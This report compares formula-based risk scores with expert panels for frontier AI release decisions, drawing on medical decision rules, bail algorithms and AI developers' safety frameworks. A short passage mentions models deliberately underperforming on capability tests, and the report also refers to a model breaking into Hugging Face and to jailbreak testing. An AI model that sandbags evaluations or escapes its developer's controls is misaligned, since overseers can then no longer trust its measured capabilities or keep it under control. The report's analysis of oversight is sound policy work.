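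Morgenstern goes further and argues that most rules can hardly beat doctors, because researchers start with what experienced doctors look for and then discard some of it. Goldberg's formulas are a counterexample. He fitted them to psychologists' ratings, without outcome data, and they still did better than most of the psychologists. A formula is more consistent than the experts it is based on but leaves out some of what they consider, so whether it beats them depends on which effect is larger. Morgenstern also suspects that doctors have absorbed the Ottawa ankle rule and would do better against it today than they did 20 years ago. A safety team that had designed its own release score would probably have absorbed that score too.

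Doctors can have information that the formula lacks, too. In a study of 206 patients with suspected clots in a deep vein, the doctors' assessment included a blood test that the Wells score did not use. They missed 19% of the clots and the score missed 46%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. A release panel would likewise see test transcripts and security reports that no fixed list of inputs had anticipated. (What a developer should do when such information contradicts the score is a question about overrides.)

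The kind of prediction may also matter. *Comparison of Statistical and Clinical Predictions of Functional Outcome after Ischemic Stroke* concluded that formulas predicted poor recovery at least as accurately as doctors did informally. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* found that early warning scores did not clearly outperform staff at judging which new arrivals were in immediate danger. Emergency staff often learn within hours whether they were right, whereas a doctor who treats a stroke in its first days may never see how well the patient recovers.

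### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the same signs usually precede the same outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or predict distant political events do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts can feel just as confident when neither condition holds.

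Decisions to release frontier models mostly fail both conditions. A committee that considered six major releases a year would have made 30 decisions after five years, fewer than an emergency doctor may make in a few shifts. The committee would also have learned little from them, because even a dangerous release would usually end without a disaster, and nobody sees what a withheld model would have done. The signs of risk also change as models do. For example, a written chain of reasoning that was easy to monitor in one model may be harder to monitor in the next.

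Some parts of the decision meet the conditions for reliable intuition. A red-team tester who tries hundreds of jailbreaks finds out within minutes whether each one worked, and can learn to predict which safeguards will break. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, because a professional may have reliable intuition for some tasks in a job but not for others. A developer could therefore give much more weight to the tester's hunch that a filter will fail within a week than to the tester's hunch about the probability of a catastrophe.

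### Experts' record on AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared their forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. For example, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the specialists had given a chance of about 9% and the superforecasters about 2%.

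The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) addresses a question closer to a release decision. It reports estimates by 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters of the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3% per year, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that one already had. By their own reasoning, the specialists should have put the current risk about five times as high.

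Nobody can yet check whether 0.3% or 1.5% was a good estimate, but the forecasters were clearly wrong about timing. There is even less evidence for cyber risk. Nine specialists estimated AI's effect on cyberattacks for Murray and colleagues, but nobody seems to have compared their figures with later attacks. OpenAI erred in the same direction as the forecasters when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

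These results support measuring a model's abilities wherever possible instead of asking people to guess them. They support using a formula less strongly, because the same experts would choose its inputs and cut-off. A limit they set in 2022, based on the abilities they expected in 2030, could have been badly out of date by 2025.

### Structured judgment

A developer can add structure to expert judgment by requiring experts to answer a fixed list of questions, having them record their ratings before they discuss the model, or making the team that wants to proceed write down its argument.

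Kahneman gives an early example of the first approach in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1950s, interviewers for the Israeli army formed a general impression of each recruit, which was almost useless for predicting the recruit's performance. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before going on to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better. The interviewers also gave an intuitive overall rating at the end, which predicted performance as well as the sum did. The structured interview had improved their intuition, although this is one case, described by the man who designed the procedure.

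Recording ratings before a discussion keeps the first speaker from influencing the other experts' ratings. Suppose five experts privately put the chance that a model is dangerous at 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 30%. If the most senior expert opens the meeting by saying 3%, the two most worried may lower their figures or say nothing. Written ratings preserve the disagreement, and the chair can ask those two what they have seen. Averaging independent ratings also cancels some individual error, as it did for Goldberg's 29 psychologists.

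Expert agreement does not replace data where data exist. In *Prediction of persistent shoulder pain in general practice*, a panel agreed on the signs that a patient's pain would last, but two models built from that consensus both predicted less well than a score derived from patient records. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the panel, because the records did not contain exactly the variables it had asked for.

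#### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use such arguments to explain their decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and also ties the argument to a particular context. A safety case for offering a model to customers through the developer's servers would therefore not cover releasing the same model for anyone to download.

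A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. To argue that a model with dangerous hacking skills is safe to release, a developer might claim that its filters block most attacks, that its staff would notice the rest, that they could shut off an attacker's access in time, that thieves could not steal the model, and that the model would not help them. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. If the conclusion needs all five claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%, which can be too low for a decision with severe consequences even though each claim looks strong on its own.

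People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for decades, and had missed serious hazards. AI developers could make the same mistake by assuming a new model is safe because earlier models caused no disaster.

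In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, they include several checks on the authors:

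- Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

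The dissent report addresses the Nimrod problem by giving someone the job of arguing that the system is unsafe. The veto changes the cut-off, because a single objection is enough to stop a run. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each would spot a fatal flaw half the time and wrongly object to 10% of safe runs. Together they would stop 87.5% of flawed runs, but also 27% of safe ones. In practice, reviewers who read the same document and work for the same company will often miss the same flaw, so the gain would be smaller.

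These guidelines apply to training, so they do not give the Safety Advisory Group a veto over releases. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice.

The evidence for structured judgment is uneven. Studies in medicine and psychology support fixed questions and independent ratings, though mostly for decisions that people make many times. Support for safety cases comes mainly from their long use in other industries, where companies also had better data and stricter regulators, so it is hard to tell how much the written argument contributed to safety. No experiment seems to have tested whether AI safety teams make better decisions when they write a safety case.

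### A test of scores and panels for AI

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a score and an expert panel for AI release decisions. Developers could make this comparison on past models, using the blind case files described for validation, which contain only what people knew on each model's release date. Cowley and colleagues note that medical researchers have compared rules with doctors' judgment on written cases. Some recommend making this comparison before any impact study, because a rule that adds nothing to doctors' judgment would not justify an impact study.

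The test could work as follows:

1. An outside body prepares files on 40 past models and fixes the outcome in advance, such as whether outsiders broke the main safeguards within 30 days.
2. Technical staff calculate the score for each model, with a formula that nobody may change once the test begins.
3. The organisers randomly divide the experts into two groups. One discusses each file freely and agrees on a probability. In the other, each expert answers a fixed list of questions and records a probability alone, then the group discusses the file and everyone records a final figure.
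4. After the final figures are in, half of the experts in each group see the score and may revise their answers.
5. The organisers compare how well each method ranked the models. They also have each method flag its 12 riskiest models and count how many of those had broken safeguards.

If every method flags the same number of models, a difference in caution won't be mistaken for a difference in skill. The fourth step would fill a gap in the medical evidence. Sanders and colleagues found five comparisons between a rule alone and doctors who could see its result, but none between doctors with the rule and doctors without it.

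Forty models would support only rough conclusions. If safeguards failed on 10 of them and a method achieved a c-index of 0.75, the margin of error would be about 0.19 either way, so the true value could be anywhere from barely better than chance to excellent. With 400 independent cases and the same proportion of failures, the margin would shrink to about 0.06. There may be 400 jailbreak reports, though there are not 400 frontier models, so developers could first test whether a severity scale such as CJS or a panel better predicts which jailbreaks attackers use within six months.

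The experts in such a study would also be free of the commercial pressure on a real committee, so their judgments could be better. Similarly, doctors may be more willing to say that an ankle needs no X-ray when they know it will be X-rayed anyway. To test judgment under that pressure, a developer would have to run the comparison on live decisions. Staff would calculate the score for each new model and keep it sealed until the Safety Advisory Group, or its equivalent, had recorded its own probability of a defined event. An outside body would hold both figures and publish them with the outcome.

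## Getting a score used, and handling overrides

A risk score achieves nothing if the safety panel ignores it, even if it predicts danger better than the panel does. Doctors often ignore clinical decision rules that they know and say they support. When people do consult a score, they often override it, and the few studies that can check the results suggest that most people override badly.

### Rules that doctors know but don't use

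Before the Canadian CT Head Rule existed, 97% of the Canadian emergency doctors in one survey said they would consider using a rule for head scans, according to *Adherence to the Canadian CT Head Rule*. In a later survey, 57% of Canadian doctors said they regularly used the finished rule, according to *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023), a review of 39 studies. The table gives the review's median results for each rule. NEXUS is an American rule for neck injuries.

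| Rule | Clinicians who had heard of it | Clinicians who said they regularly used it | Patients whose notes suggested its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian CT Head Rule | 42% | 28% | 53% |
| Canadian C-Spine Rule | 84% | 56% | 71% |
| NEXUS | no data | 7% | 77% |
| Ottawa ankle rule | 71% | 57% | 59% |
| Ottawa knee rule | 18% | 18% | 58% |

The columns draw on different studies and countries, so the differences between them are only approximate. The last column probably overstates use, because it counts notes that record the findings a rule uses. A doctor may check whether a patient can walk even if the doctor isn't thinking of the Ottawa rule. In one study, emergency doctors' notes on 158 patients never mentioned the ankle rule by name.

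American doctors neglected the ankle rule even though, in one survey, 96% of them had heard of it. When Graham, Stiell and colleagues surveyed emergency doctors in five countries in 2001, fewer than a third of the Americans said they used it frequently, compared with more than 70% of doctors in Canada and Britain.

Even in Canada, doctors relied on the ankle rule less than their reported use suggested. Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues reported in 2005 that about 90% of Canadian emergency doctors said they used it always or most of the time, but only 42% based their X-ray decisions mainly on it. Only 31% could correctly recall its parts, and a doctor who misremembers the rule is applying an unvalidated version.

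Doctors who didn't use the rule often mentioned lawsuits and patients who expected an X-ray. Surveys have also asked whether rules take too long, are too rigid for individual patients or amount to "cookbook medicine". Doctors have good reason to fear missing a fracture, since it can lead to an angry patient and a lawsuit, while a needless X-ray has almost no consequences for the doctor.

### The same barriers at an AI developer

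Each of these barriers has a rough counterpart in a company that is about to release a model.

| What discourages doctors | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Fear of missing a case | Fear of missing a launch date or losing revenue |
| Patients who expect a scan | Customers and investors who may turn to a rival |
| Fear of a lawsuit after following the rule | Fear of a lawsuit after recording a high score and releasing the model anyway |
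| Too little time to apply the rule | Tests that take longer than the release schedule allows |
| Loss of autonomy | Loss of control over the release, which staff can regain by tuning the inputs |

A doctor who ignores the ankle rule usually orders an X-ray that the patient didn't need. But a developer under commercial pressure is more likely to ignore a score when following it would mean waiting, so the public bears the risk.

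Fear of liability could also discourage developers from calculating a score. If a released model later contributed to a disaster, a recorded high score would be evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Requiring developers to score every model before release would help, because they could no longer avoid creating this evidence by skipping the score.

Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A score that depends on a slow trial will therefore describe an older model than the one awaiting release.

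Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also provides some evidence that a written rule can change a company's behaviour. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) credits earlier versions of the policy with making the company's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. This required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. A designated officer took part in their decisions, and staff who wanted to relax a safeguard knew that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. Karnofsky is an insider who led the work on the policy's latest version, and he is unsure that this goal deserved so much effort. Still, his account suggests that a score needs someone with the authority to raise it in meetings, someone doctors don't have when they learn of a rule from a journal.

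### Tuning the inputs

A company can follow its score exactly and still choose the result, because its staff decide how to run the tests. Suppose the limit is solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in one attempt. If staff allow one attempt per task, they can accurately report a score of about 30%, which is under the limit, even though the model would solve about 83% (1 − 0.7^5) with five independent attempts at each.

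Repeating a test can have the same effect. If a model's true ability is exactly at the limit, each run has a 50% chance of scoring below it and passing. A team that runs the test three times and reports the lowest result has an 87.5% chance of reporting a pass. This can happen without anyone lying, because there is usually a technical reason to prefer one run to another.

Karnofsky describes this pressure at Anthropic. Under the old policy, the company would have had to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. His account still points to a serious problem with binding scores, because the more a high score would hurt a company, the more reason it has to find a lower one.

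A developer can limit tuning by fixing the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget before anyone tests the model. It can also log every run, including failed ones. An outside body should repeat some of the tests, because the staff who run them would also keep the log.

A model can also lower the inputs to the score by deliberately underperforming on tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes this or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true capability. The upper estimate protects against a falsely low score, but it is another number that staff can dispute.

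### How often and how well people override

Medical software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions has produced a large record of overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 warnings about drug interactions in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians accepted 40% of them. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. The remaining overrides put patients at risk of harm such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

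Overrides seemed to be appropriate much less often for warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 such warnings, and reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. If that sample was typical, prescribers accepted 22 of every 100 warnings, rightly dismissed 23 and wrongly dismissed 55. Most of the appropriate overrides had a specific reason, such as a temporary dip in the patient's kidney function.

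Prescribers who had triggered more than 20 kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode an average of 70%. This is consistent with people ceasing to read warnings they see often, although the two groups may also have treated different patients. People would probably also override a release score often if it flagged every new frontier model.

In both studies, reviewers used patients' records to judge whether overrides were reasonable. Neither study established whether the overrides made patients better off. Research on judges comes closer to showing whether overrides improve outcomes.

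#### Judges and pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial. Many courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider such a score in 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the change increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime did not fall.

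Kentucky's judges could already see the scores before June 2011, when they also began receiving a recommendation, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023, *Algorithmic Help*). This allowed Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common.

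The two findings are compatible, because recommendations can sway close cases without changing most decisions for long. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the consequences judges faced for their mistakes. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the official recommendation had been release. A release score could protect executives in the same way. They might approve a borderline model because its score was low, despite private doubts.

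The most direct evidence on overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studies bail decisions in one US city. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the paper uses differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would detain, which shows how such defendants behave when released. This method has no counterpart for AI models, because usually only one developer decides whether to release a given model.

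About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

A court with thousands of cases might be able to identify the people whose overrides are usually right, but a developer could not. It would need about 200 overrides from one person to tell reliably whether they are right 60% of the time or only half the time. At three overrides a year, that would take more than 60 years.

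Public attention doesn't seem to improve how people use scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. They soon returned to their usual behaviour, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. An AI company might likewise follow its score closely in the months after a well-publicised incident without making better decisions.

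### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who started the comparison of formulas with experts, also gave the best argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data, but anyone can see that the prediction no longer holds.

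Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in 1989 and concluded that experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases, and three of its 20 mistakes involve a real broken leg. An expert corrects all three, but also overrides the formula in ten ordinary cases mistaken for exceptions. The formula was right in about eight of those ten and wrong in the other two. The overrides therefore fix five mistakes and add eight, so correct decisions fall from 80 to 77. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert changes.

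Releasing a dangerous frontier model is worse than holding back a safe one, so the highest acceptable probability of danger may be as low as 1 in 1,000. Weak evidence can justify overriding a score to hold a model back, because it only has to raise the probability above that limit. Overriding a score to release a flagged model requires strong evidence that the probability is below the limit, which is much harder to get.

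Other people can check whether a broken leg is real. It must be a specific fact that the score has no input for and that would change the prediction whatever the other inputs were. For example, staff might discover that the model's tools were switched off during the hacking tests, or that someone had stolen a copy of the model. Such a fact can also favour release. If an audit found that the answers to a test had leaked into the training data, a high score on that test would no longer be good evidence of ability.

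Neither the safety team's general confidence in a model nor a rival's launch date is a "broken leg", meaning a rare fact that justifies overriding the score. If the same exception keeps appearing, it is no longer rare, and the developer should add it to the next version of the score.

### Ways to limit overrides

A developer can allow overrides freely, require written reasons for them, allow them only toward caution (as in the draft scale for jailbreaks), let a separate body decide on them, or forbid them. The drawbacks of each option depend on whether the score overstates or understates the risk, and on how much pressure the decision-makers are under.

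Suppose 1,000 models are scored, and 100 of them are dangerous. The score flags 60 of the dangerous models and 100 of the 900 safe ones. A careful panel reverses half of the score's mistakes and a tenth of its correct results.

Suppose instead that the panel is under pressure to release, and it releases 30% of the dangerous models and 80% of the safe models that the score flagged. It stops 5% of the safe models that the score cleared, and only 25% of the dangerous ones. These rates are invented to show how the designs compare.

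| Design | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 40 | 100 |
| Free overrides, careful panel | 26 | 130 |
| Free overrides, panel under pressure | 48 | 60 |
| Overrides only toward caution, careful panel | 20 | 180 |
| Overrides only toward caution, panel under pressure | 30 | 140 |

Letting a panel override the score in either direction reduces the number of dangerous releases if the panel is careful, but if it is under pressure, the result is worse than banning overrides. Allowing overrides only toward caution leads to fewer dangerous releases than a ban does, whether the panel is careful or under pressure. However, nobody can then correct a false alarm, so more safe models stay off the market, which can be a serious drawback. For example, if a bug in a test inflated a model's risk score, the company would have to wait for a new test even though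 everyone knew about the mistake.

A complete ban on overrides has a worse flaw. Staff must release the model even when they can plainly see a danger that the score missed. Few would accept that rule for a decision that could kill many people.

Requiring written reasons slows overrides and leaves a record that others can check. When the score is wrong because it left out a decisive fact, writing the reason takes little effort, since the fact is easy to describe. But people can also write plausible reasons for a bad override, so the requirement works best if the reason must name a fact that the score left out and someone later checks whether that fact was true.

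A separate body can correct errors in both directions without being under the same pressure to launch. However, it may be slow, and it relies on the company for information. Its independence depends on who informs it and who appoints it. Anthropic now has a limited version of such a body. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on how little risk the model adds.

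A developer could also combine these designs. Any senior safety official could stop a release immediately, but only a separate body could release a model that the score had flagged, and it would have to publish its reasons first.

### Changing the rule instead

All these limits depend on the rule staying the same. A company that wrote its own rule can usually rewrite it, which can have the same effect as an override without being recorded as one.

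#### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would deal with the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. That reason is coherent, but the removal means that no result on a persuasion test can trigger the framework's safeguards. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the new structure more sensible than the old one, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards hardly mention how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

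The same rewrite lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards can achieve less. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, then share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger. Writing the exception down in advance is better than inventing it under pressure, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

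If every careful company adopted this clause, each would have to remain more careful than the rival it was responding to, which would limit how far they could undercut one another. But they could all lower their standards to just above those of the least careful developer, who would in effect set the standard for the industry.

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the framework dated from 2023, and models were now reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI wanted a broader approach that covered training as well as release.

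When a company announces new rules just as a model reaches the old limit, the timing invites suspicion that it is trying to avoid that limit, but it also matters whether the changes tighten or loosen the rules. The evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI was not trying to avoid the limit with Astra. Two weeks later, it still rated Astra Critical under the existing framework, and the changes it had already made, such as stricter isolation and monitoring, added to its costs.

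A company can also change who applies the rule. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. That report is disputed, but it is undisputed that different senior staff are now responsible for biological risk and for cyber risk. OpenAI says they report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin argues that no single team now oversees all the risks. Having a shared manager partly addresses that concern, though a manager who runs several areas may have less time to challenge a result than a team with no other job.

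#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability threshold. The new version turned the strongest future safeguards, such as protection against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to match a competitor's better ones if it could do so at a similar cost.

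The company added two kinds of public document in return. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals, and Anthropic will grade its own progress toward them. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company decided to proceed.

The exception for rivals had already grown before this. Williams and Freund report that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the third, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

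Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible".

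Competition is a factor in all of these. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Karnofsky adds that binding commitments are hard to get right years in advance. A bad one can force a company to work on the wrong safeguard, or to satisfy the commitment's wording but not its purpose. He also expects risk reports to be more honest now that a worrying conclusion no longer obliges the company to stop.

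Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to break the old rule, but argues that the company still broke commitments and made future ones harder to believe. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answers that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically.

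Chris Painter, the director of METR, liked the emphasis on public reporting. But Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports his concern about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single step seems alarming. His concern is a good argument for fixed limits, even imperfect ones, because small increases in risk that each pass review can add up to an unacceptable total.

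Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to think it was better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured, especially since they had already doubted it would pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more.

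Anthropic's reasons are strongest for the security standards, since promising security that it cannot achieve protects nobody. They are weaker on the pressure to report low capabilities. The company could also have reduced that pressure by having outsiders measure capabilities, without removing the consequence of a high result. Instead, it removed the consequence and still does most of the measuring itself. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has withheld significant parts of the report from the public, although the company says it is running trials of wider review.

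#### What California requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require anyone to approve the change, and it does not forbid weakening the framework. A developer could apparently relax a limit, release a model that the old limit would have stopped, and explain the change a few weeks later.

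The public justification is still useful because critics can dispute its specifics, as they did with Anthropic. But a rule that a company can change during a decision does little to restrain that decision. Medical researchers address a similar problem by fixing a rule before they test it on new patients, and a regulator could adapt the idea. Stricter limits would take effect at once, while looser ones would apply only to models whose testing had not yet begun. For the first model assessed under the new rule, the developer would also publish the result under the old rule, so that anyone could see whether the change had affected the decision.

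## Measuring whether a score changes decisions

A developer can guard its score against tampering, limit overrides, and still make every decision it would have made without the score. Finding out whether the score matters requires an impact study, which compares decisions made with it to decisions made without it. Medical researchers have run a few dozen randomised impact studies, and some very accurate rules changed little.

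### Why accuracy does not show benefit

People may ignore an accurate score, or it may support what they were going to do anyway. They may also respond to it with the wrong action. For example, if a score correctly showed that a model could sabotage its developer's work, the panel would do little good by adding filters against malicious users.

How often a score changes decisions depends on two rates:

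share of decisions changed = share of cases where the score and the people disagree × share of those cases in which the people give way

Suppose a score disagrees with a release panel about 8 of 40 models, and the panel changes its decision on four of them, or 10% of the 40 decisions. The score's benefit depends on those four models. Its accuracy on all 40 is a poor guide to its accuracy on those four, because a score that is right about 36 of the 40 could be wrong about all four.

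Better decisions don't guarantee better outcomes. Sanders and colleagues, in their 2017 review of randomised trials, cite an analysis of many diagnostic test trials in which a test's effect on doctors' decisions did not correlate with its effect on patients' health. A rule can also help without being more accurate than doctors, for instance by letting them act sooner.

### The Ottawa ankle rule in use

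The ankle rule was an early success. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) covers 2,342 adults seen at two Ontario hospitals in the five months before and after doctors at one of them adopted the rule. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at that hospital and rose by 2% at the other. The rule identified all 74 ankle fractures, and X-ray use did not climb back during the next year. Patients without a fracture spent 80 minutes in the department if they had no X-ray, compared with 116 minutes if they did, although doctors may have skipped the X-ray mainly for mild injuries.

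Doctors had been X-raying most patients, so the rate had plenty of room to fall. The researchers also promoted the rule with expensive methods that many hospitals could not have kept up. But each group had only one hospital, and the hospitals were not assigned at random, so some other difference between them could have contributed. A French trial that assigned hospitals at random supports the result. Doctors who were encouraged to use the rule X-rayed 76% of patients, compared with 99% at the other hospitals. Three patients in the rule group later turned out to have fractures that doctors had not X-rayed. There may have been more, because the researchers did not actively follow patients up.

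In a later programme in Ontario, trained experts taught the rule in one-hour sessions to staff from 63 hospitals, who rated the rule and the sessions highly. Researchers then checked ten of these hospitals and found that the share of patients who had an X-ray had gone from 73% to 78%, a change that could be due to chance. The share fell from 75% to 65% at five comparison hospitals, which had declined the sessions because they were already introducing the rule themselves. Teaching without local follow-through apparently had no effect, and the hospitals where X-ray use fell had already decided to change. A comparison between AI companies that volunteer to use a score and companies that don't would have the same problem, since the volunteers may already be more careful.

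The rule's place in the process also matters. In one Canadian trial, staff applied it when patients arrived and sent those with a positive result straight to X-ray. Patients with a negative result had the usual examination, and a doctor could still order an X-ray afterward, so the rule could not prevent one. The trial found no difference in X-ray requests and no clear saving of time.

### One programme, two results

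Ian Stiell, who led the development of the ankle rule, and his colleagues later tested two more rules at the same 12 Canadian emergency departments. *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) reports the trial on neck injuries, and *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2010) reports the one on minor head injuries. In each trial, the researchers paired similar hospitals and randomly chose one of each pair to introduce the rule.

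The programme was designed to be cheap. Doctors agreed to follow the rule, attended a one-hour session, and received pocket cards and posters. When they ordered a scan, they had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or give a reason for overriding it. The table compares the year before the programme with the year after it began.

| | Neck rule | Head rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,824 | 4,531 |
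| Patients scanned, hospitals with the programme | 61.7%, then 53.3% | 62.8%, then 76.2% |
| Patients scanned, comparison hospitals | 52.8%, then 58.9% | 67.5%, then 74.1% |
| Scanning rate that earlier research suggested was possible | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Important injuries the rule caught | 23 of 23 | 88 of 88 |
| Forms on which doctors interpreted the rule correctly | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Scans ordered although the rule was negative | 40 of 1,672 | 141 of 909 |

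Scans fell at all six hospitals that introduced the neck rule and rose at all six that did not. The starting rates were uneven, so some of the change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low figures to move back towards the average. That would bring the two groups' rates closer, but it would not make them cross and keep moving apart. After the trial, the researchers withdrew the programme and kept collecting data for a year without telling the hospitals. The scanning rate stayed at 53.1% where doctors had learned the rule and rose to 61.7% at the other hospitals.

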